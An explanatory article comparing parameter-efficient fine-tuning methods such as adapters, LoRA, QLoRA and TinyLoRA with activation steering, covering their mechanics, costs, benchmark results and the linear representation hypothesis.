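# Parameter-efficient fine-tuning and representation steering as ways of controlling language models

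## What it means to control a model, and what the control costs

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Companies train such a model once, at great expense, but they or their users often want it to behave differently later, for example to write in another tone or refuse certain requests. Two families of methods make such changes without retraining the whole model. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) trains a small number of added or selected parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. Representation steering, also known as activation steering, edits the vectors that the model computes while it runs. Which gives more control for its cost depends on how one defines control and which costs one counts.

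### How a transformer works

Almost all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings information to a token from the tokens before it, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The model uses the probabilities to pick the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation.

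A layer does not replace the vector that it receives. It reads the vector, computes an output and adds that output back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the running vector for each token, the residual stream, as a channel through which all the layers communicate. After layer $\ell$ the stream is a plain sum:

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(a^{(k)} + m^{(k)}\right)$$

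Here $h^{(0)}$ is the embedding, and $a^{(k)}$ and $m^{(k)}$ are the outputs of attention and the MLP in layer $k$. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. The same is true of a vector added from outside, and steering relies on this. If an engineer adds a vector at layer 15, every later layer can read it just as it reads the outputs of the model's own layers.

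A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers in its matrices. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every input. An activation is a vector that the model computes anew for each input as it processes a token, such as the residual stream at a given layer. Some papers call activations "hidden representations". PEFT mostly changes weights and steering changes activations, but the two overlap. For example, representation fine-tuning (ReFT) trains new parameters whose only function is to edit activations, so it belongs to both families.

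### Training, full fine-tuning and prompting

During training the model reads existing text and assigns a probability to each token, given the tokens before it. The language-modelling loss is the average penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $x_1,\dots,x_T$ for the tokens. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.61. An algorithm named backpropagation computes the gradient, that is, how the loss would change with each weight. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Training consists of a very large number of such steps.

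Full fine-tuning continues training on a smaller dataset that shows the wanted behaviour, and it may change every weight. When the data are example answers, papers often call this supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Full fine-tuning is powerful but needs a lot of memory and storage. Besides the weights, the computer has to hold a gradient for each weight and usually two running averages that the optimiser keeps, and every fine-tuned variant is another full-sized model to store. PEFT methods such as LoRA, which trains two thin matrices beside a frozen weight matrix, avoid most of this extra memory and storage.

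Prompting avoids all of this, because the user just writes the request into the input and nobody trains anything. Fine-tuning and steering are therefore worth using only if they control the model better than a prompt does, and often they do not. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 concepts from personality, sentiment and language use. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 4 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The researchers combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which one low score reduces more than it would an ordinary average (4, 4 and 1 give 2.0 instead of 3.0). On the model Gemma-2-9B, a plain prompt scored 3.10, the best steering vector scored 2.56 and the unaltered model scored 0.81. That steering vector was a fixed vector that the researchers trained and added to the model's activations. The gap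 between prompting and steering came largely from narrow requests. On the broadest personality traits, a simple vector, the difference between average activations with and without the trait, scored 3.10 and the prompt scored 2.99. When the answer had to contain a particular expression, such as "hooray", that kind of vector scored about 0.1 and the prompt about 3.

Newer steering vectors have narrowed the gap with prompting and outperform it on some tasks. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) filtered incidental topic and style out of their vectors before adding them. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting still scored higher on AxBench, a benchmark of open-ended concepts, by 1.03 to 0.84 on a scale of 0 to 2. The vector scored higher on truthfulness (92.2 to 71.9 out of 100), personality (82.4 to 70.4) and emotion (89.4 to 76.7), and the truthfulness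 prompt left the model below its unaltered score of 79.5. The comparison somewhat favored the vector, because the researchers tuned its strength for each concept but used one short instruction as the prompt. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for another new method, which compares well with prompting on AxBench and personas but does worse on complex instructions.

Prompts also have known weaknesses. Small changes in wording can change the result, and *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) notes that models can drift from their instructions over long conversations. It is unclear how much this drift favours steering. Xenos and colleagues found that over 20 turns older steering methods drifted too, and that their own vector in the end only matched a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation.

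### Four tests of control

A method gives control over a behaviour to the extent that it passes four tests:

- The wanted behaviour appears.
- It appears on new inputs, which played no part in building the change.
- The user can set its strength.
- Other behaviour stays intact.

Most experiments test whether the behaviour appears, and most include at least a mild test on new inputs. Xu and colleagues, for example, built their vectors from 70 questions per concept and scored them on 30 others of the same kind. Fewer experiments vary the strength systematically. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) proposes a protocol with six measurements, four of which correspond closely to the tests above. The other two test whether an edit can also push behaviour in the opposite direction, and whether feedback can guide it towards a chosen target. To test strength, the protocol tries a grid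 of multipliers and keeps everything else about the edit fixed.

The strength of a control and how well it leaves other attributes intact can both be measured. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025), Chang, Schnabel and colleagues treat a text as a point in a space whose axes are measurable attributes such as reading difficulty, formality and length, each scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose a user wants to raise difficulty from 0.3 to 0.7 without changing length, but the rewritten text reaches a difficulty of only 0.5 and its length rises by 0.15. The change in difficulty falls short by 0.2 of the requested 0.4, so the miscalibration is 0.5. The side-effect score is the distance the text moved perpendicular to the requested direction, 0.15, divided by the total distance it moved, 0.25, which gives 0.6.

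Chang and colleagues applied these measures to prompted models and got poor results. In the Llama 3.1 family, median miscalibration fell from 0.667 at 8 billion weights to 0.455 at 70 billion. Side effects hardly improved with size. The best Llama model still had a median side-effect score of 0.718, and more careful prompts, including ones that told the model to change nothing else, did not solve the problem. So although prompting is a strong baseline for producing a behaviour, it is a weaker one for avoiding side effects.

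*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) distinguishes efficacy (whether the target property changed) from specificity (whether everything else stayed the same), and gives particular attention to properties closely related to the target. For example, an edit that stops a model from refusing harmless questions may also weaken its refusal of harmful questions while leaving its general knowledge intact, so a test of general knowledge alone would miss the damage. The paper also examines whether these related properties hold up under adversarial attack.

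### Overhead is several costs

The overhead of a method is a list of separate costs:

- the number of parameters it trains
- the data it needs
- the computing time and memory of training
- the storage for each trained change
- the extra time at each run
- the effort of tuning it
- its side effects

Side effects appear here as well as among the tests of control because users can often get a stronger effect by accepting more side effects.

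A method can use little of one resource and a lot of another. IA3 is a PEFT method that trains only vectors that rescale some of the model's activations. In experiments on the small model Llama-3.2-1B, Tenison, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Sequence-Compressed Low-Rank Subspaces*, trained 0.01% of the parameters with IA3 and 0.45% with LoRA. On reasoning tasks, IA3 had slightly higher peak memory use, at 19.83 gigabytes against 19.06 for LoRA. The difference is small and comes from single runs, but training fewer parameters did not save memory in these runs.

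Training fewer parameters reduces the memory needed for gradients and the optimiser's averages, but backpropagation also needs the activations from the forward computation. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) explains that the size of these activations depends on the batch size, the length of the text and the width and depth of the model, not on the number of trained parameters. IA3 applies its multipliers to full-sized activations at many points, and the computer has to keep those activations in memory until it has computed the gradients.

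Steering also takes some less obvious work, mainly in tuning. A steering vector for a model with two billion weights holds only about two thousand numbers. But Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* that finding a good strength usually means sampling hundreds of steered answers for each vector, because a strength that suits one vector may not suit the next. They instead train the strength together with the direction, which requires only a single tuning search before training.

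### Eight criteria and a first comparison

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt to compare all these methods on one scale, though the comparison is conceptual. It argues that steering is a form of model adaptation in its own right and rates it beside the established forms on eight criteria. A method is reliable if the model behaves stably across repeated trials and varied inputs within a domain, and it generalises if its effects transfer to settings absent from training. It is specific if it leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged, and composable if several changes can be combined without harmful interference. It is usable if it is easy to apply, and reversible if a change can be undone or adjusted without lasting effects. The other two criteria are compute efficiency and data efficiency.

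In the table, a plus means that studies commonly demonstrate the property, a minus means that they regularly report a limitation or drawback, and a zero means that the evidence is mixed, thin or dependent on the task. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the weights on people's preferences. Adapters are small trained modules between the layers, and soft prompts are trained vectors placed before the input. The last three columns are forms of steering: vectors computed from contrasting examples, trained edits such as ReFT, and directions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that breaks activations into many rarely active directions.

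| Criterion | Prompting | Full fine-tuning, RLHF | Adapters | LoRA, soft prompts | Difference vectors | Trained edits | SAE directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 | + | + | + | + | + | 0 |
| Generalisation | 0 | + | + | + | 0 | + | + |
| Specificity | 0 | − | 0 | 0 | + | + | + |
| Compute efficiency | + | − | + | + | + | 0 | − |
| Data efficiency | + | − | − | 0 | + | 0 | − |
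| Composability | + | − | + | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Usability | + | − | − | − | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversibility | + | − | + | + | + | + | + |

On these ratings, difference vectors are more specific than LoRA and need less data, while LoRA generalises and combines better. The researchers based the ratings on their reading of earlier papers, without taking measurements of their own, and they call the results "indicative rather than definitive". The three-step scale is also coarse. For example, LoRA and difference vectors both get a plus for compute, although LoRA needs a training run and a difference vector needs only forward passes over some examples. Strength is rated only as part of reversibility.

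Some of the pluses rest on narrow evidence. Difference vectors get theirs for specificity on the basis of 2–4% losses on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that would not reveal damage close to the target. Ostermann and colleagues put unintended effects on other attributes first among steering's open problems. The ratings for trained edits come almost entirely from the paper that introduced ReFT, which presented it as a rival to LoRA for fine-tuning. If ReFT is counted as PEFT, no remaining form of steering has a plus for reliability, generalisation and specificity together.

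Experiments that test parameter-efficient fine-tuning and steering on the same model and task would provide better evidence. Ostermann and colleagues found few of these, because most steering papers compare one steering method with another or with a prompt.

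## How parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes a model

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) methods differ mainly in where they put their trained parameters. The position determines how the change can affect the model's computation and whether an engineer can merge the change (add it to the original weights) so that the changed model runs as fast as the original.

### Adapters, prefixes and soft prompts

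Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, inserted small new layers, called adapters, into BERT, an early transformer used mostly for classifying text. An adapter compresses a token's vector $h$ from $d$ numbers to $m$, applies a nonlinear function $f$, expands the result back to $d$ numbers and adds it to $h$:

$$h' = h + W_{\text{up}}\, f(W_{\text{down}}h + b_1) + b_2$$

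Each adapter has $2md + d + m$ trained parameters, or 132,160 for $d = 1{,}024$ and $m = 64$. Its two matrices start close to zero, so at first the adapter passes its input on almost unchanged. Training could fail when the adapter initially changed its input too much. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, adapters scored 80.0 on average and full fine-tuning scored 80.4, with adapters training only 3.6% as many parameters.

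An adapter cannot be merged into a single weight matrix because it has a nonlinear function between its two matrices. The model therefore has to run the extra layers one after another. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) timed two adapter designs in GPT-2 medium. Small adapters slowed the model by 2–3% when it processed 32 long texts at once. Larger ones slowed it by 21–30% on a single short text, which is closer to how a chatbot runs.

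Prefix-tuning leaves the layers alone and gives them something extra to read. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, placed a few invented positions before the text and trained the activations at those positions directly, in every layer:

$$h_i = \begin{cases} P_\theta[i] & \text{if } i \text{ is in the prefix} \\ \mathrm{LM}_\phi(z_i, h_{<i}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the trained matrix, $\mathrm{LM}_\phi$ is the frozen model and $z_i$ is the token at position $i$. The real tokens attend to the prefix as if it were earlier text. Training $P_\theta$ directly was unstable, so Li and Liang generated it with a small network, which they discarded after training. With 0.1% of the parameters, the method roughly matched full fine-tuning at turning tables into sentences. It did worse at summarising news, where it scored 35.05 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference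 summary, compared with 37.25 for full fine-tuning.

A soft prompt is a simpler version that trains vectors only at the input. *Scaled Prompt-Tuning for Few-Shot Natural Language Generation* (2023) writes the model's input as $[X_p; X_e]$, where $X_e$ holds the embeddings of the real tokens and $X_p$ holds $k$ trained vectors of the same width. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) found that soft prompts matched full fine-tuning once models exceeded billions of parameters. But in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) could not get reasonable accuracy from soft prompts on a three-billion-parameter model, and Hu and colleagues saw performance on GPT-3 drop when they trained more than 256 vectors.

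Prefixes and soft prompts cannot be merged into the model's weights either, because they are extra inputs and leave the weights unchanged. They also take up part of the context window.

### Biases and rescaling

Other methods adjust numbers that a layer already uses. A linear layer computes $Wx + b$, where the bias $b$ is a fixed vector that the layer adds whatever the input. Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021), in *BitFit*, froze $W$ and trained only $b$:

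$$y = Wx + (b + \Delta b)$$

BitFit's trained biases replace the old ones, so the change needs no separate merging step. Adding a bias means adding a fixed vector, which is also the basic operation of steering. Biases made up 0.08% of the larger BERT model's parameters, and training only them gave an average score of 84.2 on GLUE's validation data, against 84.1 for full fine-tuning. BitFit did better than full fine-tuning on small datasets (73.2 against 71.9 on a task with 2,500 examples) and worse on large ones (84.4 against 85.5 on a task with 393,000). The choice of parameters mattered as well as their number. On the smaller BERT model, training the biases gave 82.4, while training an equal number of randomly chosen parameters gave 78.5.

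IA3, the method that Liu and colleagues introduced, multiplies activations by trained vectors. Attention compares a query vector from one token with key vectors from the others, and uses the match to decide how much of each token's value vector to bring over. IA3 rescales the keys, the values and the inner activations of the MLP:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,(l_k \odot K^\top)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)(l_v \odot V), \qquad \big(l_{\text{ff}} \odot \gamma(W_1x)\big)W_2$$

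The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\gamma$ is the MLP's nonlinear function. Every entry in the three vectors starts at 1, so the model is unchanged before training. A trained entry of 1.5 makes its coordinate 50% larger in magnitude, and an entry of 0 sets it to zero.

Merging works because each multiplication is next to a matrix, and $l \odot Wx = (l \odot W)x$. The guide *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) lists $l_{\text{ff}}$ as remaining overhead at run time, but multiplying the rows of $W_2$ by $l_{\text{ff}}$ removes that too.

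Liu and colleagues compared IA3 with nine other PEFT methods on tasks with 20 to 70 training examples, and only IA3 beat full fine-tuning. They then built a training recipe around IA3 for a model with 11 billion parameters. The model reached 72.4% accuracy on new tasks, while GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and the examples written into its prompt, reached 66.6%. The recipe also included extra loss terms and a round of preliminary training for IA3's vectors, so the result can't be attributed to IA3 alone.

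### LoRA

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, is now the leading PEFT method. It keeps a weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin trained matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ turns $d_{\text{in}}$ numbers into $d_{\text{out}}$, then $A$ has $r$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, and $B$ has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $r$ columns, where $r$ is the rank. For each input, $A$ computes $r$ numbers, and $B$ uses them as weights to add up its $r$ columns, which are fixed directions. LoRA can therefore change the layer's output only along combinations of those directions. The engineer sets the constant $\alpha$.

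A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size in large models, has 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, $A$ and $B$ have $8 \times 4{,}096 = 32{,}768$ numbers each. Together they have 65,536, or 0.39% as many as the full matrix. Rank 64 would need eight times as many, or 3.1%.

At the start of training, $A$ holds small random numbers and $B$ holds zeros. The product is therefore zero and the model behaves exactly as before. Only one of the two matrices can start at zero, as their gradients show. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $W'$, then

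$$\nabla_B L = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,GA^\top, \qquad \nabla_A L = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^\top G$$

When $B = 0$, the gradient for $A$ is zero, so the first step changes only $B$. After that, both matrices can change. If both started at zero, neither would ever change.

The factor $\alpha/r$ reduces the need to retune the learning rate when the rank changes. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that $BA$ is a sum of $r$ rank-one matrices, each with the same expected first update. Dividing by $r$ turns the sum into an average, whose expected size does not depend on the rank. In the company's experiments, the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512.

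During training, the computer stores $W$ once and keeps gradients and optimiser averages only for $A$ and $B$. In the example above, $A$ and $B$ contain 196,608 numbers, whereas full fine-tuning would train about 50 million. Hu and colleagues cut the memory for training GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. When they used rank 4 on two types of attention matrix, the file for each trained task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Memory use fell much less than file size because the frozen model must still be held in memory.

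An engineer merges the matrices by computing $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ once and storing the result in place of $W$. The merged matrix has the same shape as $W$, so running it takes no extra computation. Subtracting the same product restores the original. A merged model carries only one change, so a server that handles many differently tuned models at once usually keeps the small matrices separate.

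Hu and colleagues compared LoRA with the older methods on GPT-3. The table shows two of their three tasks. In WikiSQL, the model writes a database query that answers a question, and in MultiNLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from another. Results varied between runs by about 0.5 points on WikiSQL and 0.1 on MultiNLI.

| Method | Trained parameters (millions) | WikiSQL (%) | MultiNLI (%) |
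|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 175,255.8 | 73.8 | 89.5 |
| BitFit | 14.2 | 71.3 | 91.0 |
| Soft prompt | 3.2 | 63.1 | 88.6 |
| Prefix in every layer | 20.2 | 70.1 | 89.5 |
| Adapters | 7.1 | 71.9 | 89.8 |
| Adapters, larger | 40.1 | 73.2 | 91.5 |
| LoRA | 4.7 | 73.4 | 91.7 |
| LoRA, larger | 37.7 | 74.0 | 91.6 |

LoRA did best for its size, though the larger adapters came close. Its lasting advantage over adapters is that it can be merged.

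Advice on where to apply LoRA has changed. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices and found it better to spread a fixed number of parameters over several types of matrix than to give one type a higher rank. On WikiSQL, adapting only the query matrices at rank 8 gave 70.4% accuracy, while adapting the query and value matrices at rank 4 gave 73.7%. They left the MLPs for later work. Thinking Machines later found that the MLPs are the most important place to apply LoRA. On Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA on the MLPs alone did better than LoRA on attention alone, even when both had about 0.25 billion trained parameters, and applying it to both did not improve results over the MLPs alone.

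### DoRA and QLoRA

Researchers have since proposed many variants of LoRA. *DoRA* (2024) separates the length of each column of a weight matrix from its direction and trains the two separately, using LoRA for the direction. *CrossVLA* (2026), which applied it to a model that controls robots, writes the result as

$$W' = m \odot \frac{W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA}{\left\lVert W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA \right\rVert_{\text{col}}}$$

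The denominator is the length of each column, and $m$ is a trained vector of new lengths. Plain LoRA has to use the same two matrices to change both length and direction. NVIDIA reports that DoRA, which its researchers developed, scores 1.0 to 4.4 points higher than LoRA on commonsense reasoning with several Llama models.

DoRA can be merged, because the whole expression is a matrix of the same size as the original. Before merging, it can use much more memory than LoRA. In *CrossVLA*, DoRA had barely more trained parameters than LoRA (34.08 million against 33.55 million), but peak memory rose from 17.93 gigabytes with LoRA to 26.17 with DoRA, because the program built the full combined matrix at each layer.

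QLoRA saves memory on the frozen part. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, stored the original weights with 4 bits each where 16 is usual, and trained ordinary LoRA matrices at higher precision beside them:

$$y = \mathrm{dequant}(W_{\text{4-bit}})\,x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

The function $\mathrm{dequant}$ turns the 4-bit codes back into approximate weights for the calculation. Gradients pass through these weights, which stay fixed, to reach $A$ and $B$. Because four bits allow only 16 values, QLoRA spaces them to suit the bell-shaped distribution that weights usually have, so that each value represents about the same number of weights. It also compresses the scaling constants that the conversion needs. *Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods for Portuguese Question Answering* (2026) puts this saving at about 0.37 bits per parameter, or roughly three gigabytes for a model with 65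 billion parameters. Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned a model of that size on a single 48-gigabyte graphics processor, whereas ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning needs more than 780 gigabytes of memory.

Merging the update into a quantized model is more complicated than merging with plain LoRA, because the engineer must first expand the weights to 16 bits. The merged model then either stays at that larger size or is rounded again, which may slightly alter what it learned.

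### Why so few parameters can be enough

A model with billions of weights has an enormous number of possible changes, but a useful change may need only a few of them. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this by restricting training to a small random slice of the possibilities:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P(\theta_d)$$

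Here $\theta_0$ holds all the original weights, $\theta_d$ holds $d$ trained numbers and $P$ is a fixed random projection that spreads those numbers over the whole model. The researchers looked for the smallest $d$ that reached 90% of the score of full fine-tuning, and called it the intrinsic dimension of the task. This standard is lenient, since 76.5% counts as success if full fine-tuning reaches 85%. Even so, RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of weights, met it with only 207 trained numbers on a paraphrase recognition task and 774 on a task of matching duplicate questions.

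The intrinsic dimension fell during pretraining and was generally lower in larger models. Aghajanyan and colleagues infer that a well-trained model already contains most of what a new task requires, so fine-tuning only has to specify a little more. Ben-Zaken and colleagues similarly suggest, based on BitFit, that fine-tuning mainly exposes knowledge the model already has.

This work led Hu and colleagues to guess that weight updates could have low rank, and their tests supported the guess. On WikiSQL, GPT-3 scored 73.4% with rank-1 updates to its query and value matrices and 73.5% with rank-64 updates. The strongest directions learned at rank 8 and rank 64 overlapped substantially, but most of the others did not. The researchers did not expect a small rank to be enough for every task, and noted that retraining the whole model could certainly do better if the new task were in a language missing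 from the original training.

### Where LoRA runs out of capacity

Thinking Machines tested the limit by varying both the rank and the amount of data. It trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on one dataset of instructions with answers and one of worked reasoning. It compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512, searching for the best learning rate in each condition. At high rank, LoRA lowered the loss as fast as full fine-tuning. At lower ranks, it kept up at first but then fell behind, and this happened sooner as the rank decreased.

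Thinking Machines explains this in terms of storage capacity. Earlier research found that a network can store about two bits of information per parameter, and ordinary text contains roughly one bit per token that a model can't predict. Rank-1 LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B has about three million parameters, so it could memorise around six million tokens, though learning a general pattern takes much less capacity than memorising every example. Most datasets for adjusting a model's behaviour fit comfortably within the capacity of a moderate-rank LoRA, but datasets on the scale of the original training do not. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) studied both kinds, using about 100,000 prompt-response pairs and about 20 billion tokens of raw text. Thinking Machines cites it for the agreed point that LoRA falls behind on very large datasets.

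In the company's experiments, LoRA had to be applied to all the layers, especially the MLPs, and needed a learning rate about ten times as high as full fine-tuning. Its performance also fell more than that of full fine-tuning when each training step averaged over a large batch of examples, and raising the rank did not help. Because the supervised experiments measured loss, they show that LoRA can learn a dataset as well as full fine-tuning, but not whether the two trained models behave alike on other inputs.

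In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and learns from a reward for each one. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained this way on mathematics problems, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. A reward for a right or wrong answer carries at most one bit of information, so training on 10,000 problems with 32 answers each supplies at most 320,000 bits. This is far fewer than the number of parameters in a rank-1 LoRA.

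### Learning with 13 parameters

If rewards carry so little information, LoRA at rank 1 may still be larger than necessary. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced it much further with a method named TinyLoRA:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_iP_i\right)V^\top$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from a singular value decomposition of $W$, which finds the input and output directions along which $W$ acts most strongly. The researchers kept the two strongest of each. Each $P_i$ is a fixed random matrix, here two by two, and training changes only the numbers $v_i$. Many weight matrices can share the same $v$, so training as few as one number can alter matrices throughout the model.

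Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school mathematics problems. The model wrote four answers to each problem and received a reward when the final answer exactly matched the correct one. Each size of update was tested at several learning rates, and results were averaged over three random seeds. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters (26 bytes) and to 95% with 120. Training on example answers instead gave only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

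The jump from 76% to 91% probably overstates what the model learned. In a second set-up, with different training data and a different prompt format, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before any training and 91.8% after training 13 parameters. The average over six mathematics benchmarks, most of them harder than GSM8K, is more convincing evidence. It rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters and to 53.2% with 196. Full fine-tuning reached 55.2%, so training 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning.

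The result also depends on the model. Llama barely improved with fewer than five parameters and needed about 500 to reach 85% on GSM8K. Qwen models may have seen similar problems in their original training, which is why Thinking Machines had chosen Llama for its own mathematics tests. Morris and colleagues, who tested only mathematics, suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and that training mainly changed its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. The finding suggests that a very small update can control a model by bringing out behaviour it is already close to producing, but not that 13 parameters could teach it new facts.

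### What the user specifies

Users of PEFT describe the behaviour they want through data, and there are three common forms. With example answers, training raises the probability of each token in the answers, using the language-modelling loss. With preference pairs, each prompt $x$ comes with a better answer $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$. A widely used method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

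$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $p_0$ is the model before training, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. The loss falls when the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. With rewards, the model writes an answer $y$, a program or another model scores it as $R(y)$, and training follows the gradient

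$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,R(y)\right]$$

which makes answers with high rewards more likely.

These formulas score the model's outputs, not what happens inside it. Gradient descent finds a change to the trainable parameters that improves the score. The engineer chooses which matrices can change and the rank of the update, but the data and the random starting values determine which directions the update uses. Representation fine-tuning, which edits activations, also learns its edit this way.

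Suppose a company wants politer replies and trains a model on 500 polite examples, most of which also happen to be long. The training will probably make the model wordier as well as more polite, because longer replies fit the examples better. Morris and colleagues make the general point that nothing in example answers marks which features matter, so the model has to learn the useful and incidental ones together. Preference pairs can help if the two answers differ only in politeness. Rewards help because, over many answers, they consistently reinforce only the features that go with a high reward. But if longer answers tend to score higher, the model will learn to write longer answers.

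It is hard to tell what a fine-tuning update does by inspecting it. Ben-Zaken and colleagues counted this among the drawbacks of full fine-tuning, and hoped that confining the change to a known set of parameters would help. An engineer then knows where the change is, but still has to test the model's behaviour to find out what the change does, including behaviour that the training data never covered.

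## How representation steering changes a model

To steer a model, an engineer usually looks for a direction in its activations associated with the desired behaviour, rather than leaving gradient descent to find a change. The engineer then shifts the activations along that direction as the model generates text. This works only if such a direction exists and the later layers respond to the shift.

### Concepts as directions

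In many models, the residual stream holds 4,096 numbers for each token, so an activation is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and a direction is one way that point can move. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent concepts as directions in this space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the idea became prominent partly because of a 2013 discovery about word vectors. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equalled "man" minus "woman", so a single vector seemed to represent gender. The pattern was less general than it first seemed, as GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of such analogies on one test but less than 30% on a larger one.

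A model represents far more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular, though they can be nearly so. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a model can store this way, and still read with linear operations, can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Each activation combines only a few of these features. In an example from *How to track your tangent space* (2026), "Paris" might be a sum of "France", "capital cities" and "art", with very little "baseball". Because the directions overlap slightly, steering along one also changes the others a little.

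The hypothesis combines several claims, and one can be true without another. One claim is that a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of an activation's entries using trained weights, can detect the concept. Another is that adding a vector to the activation changes the concept in the model's output. Steering needs the second claim, which a successful probe does not establish because the probe may detect information that the later layers never use.

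The evidence that models represent concepts as linear directions is mixed, and it depends on how researchers define the concept. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes could tell black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. Probes that instead distinguished the player's pieces from the opponent's reached 99%. Other studies that Lee and colleagues survey found directions for sentiment, refusal and political perspective. Strengthening a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet made the model write about the bridge.

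Some models arrange other concepts in curves, with the days of the week and the months of the year in circles and numbers in a spiral. The step from Monday to Tuesday then points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, so no fixed vector can turn every day into the next. Researchers also found linear representations for relations that are common in training text, such as country and capital, but not for rare ones, such as company and chief executive. Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis can be tested only for a particular model, layer, concept and dataset. Ostermann and colleagues reply in effect that steering needs only places in the network where a simple change has a predictable result.

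### Building a steering vector

The best-known procedure is contrastive activation addition (CAA). In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used it on seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and willingness to accept correction. They started with questions that had two answer choices. One question asked whether the model would consent to a change that made it use more slang, with "yes" as answer A and "no" as answer B. They put each question in the dataset twice, once ending with the letter of the answer that matched the behaviour and once with the other letter.

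The researchers ran both versions through the model and recorded the residual stream at the answer letter. The steering vector for layer $\ell$ is the average difference over all $n$ pairs:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_\ell(x_i^{+}) - h_\ell(x_i^{-})\right)$$

Here $x_i^{+}$ is the version that shows the behaviour and $x_i^{-}$ is the one that does not. The two versions differ only in the last letter, so the topic and wording of the question cancel out. The difference between the letters themselves also cancels if A and B match the behaviour about equally often.

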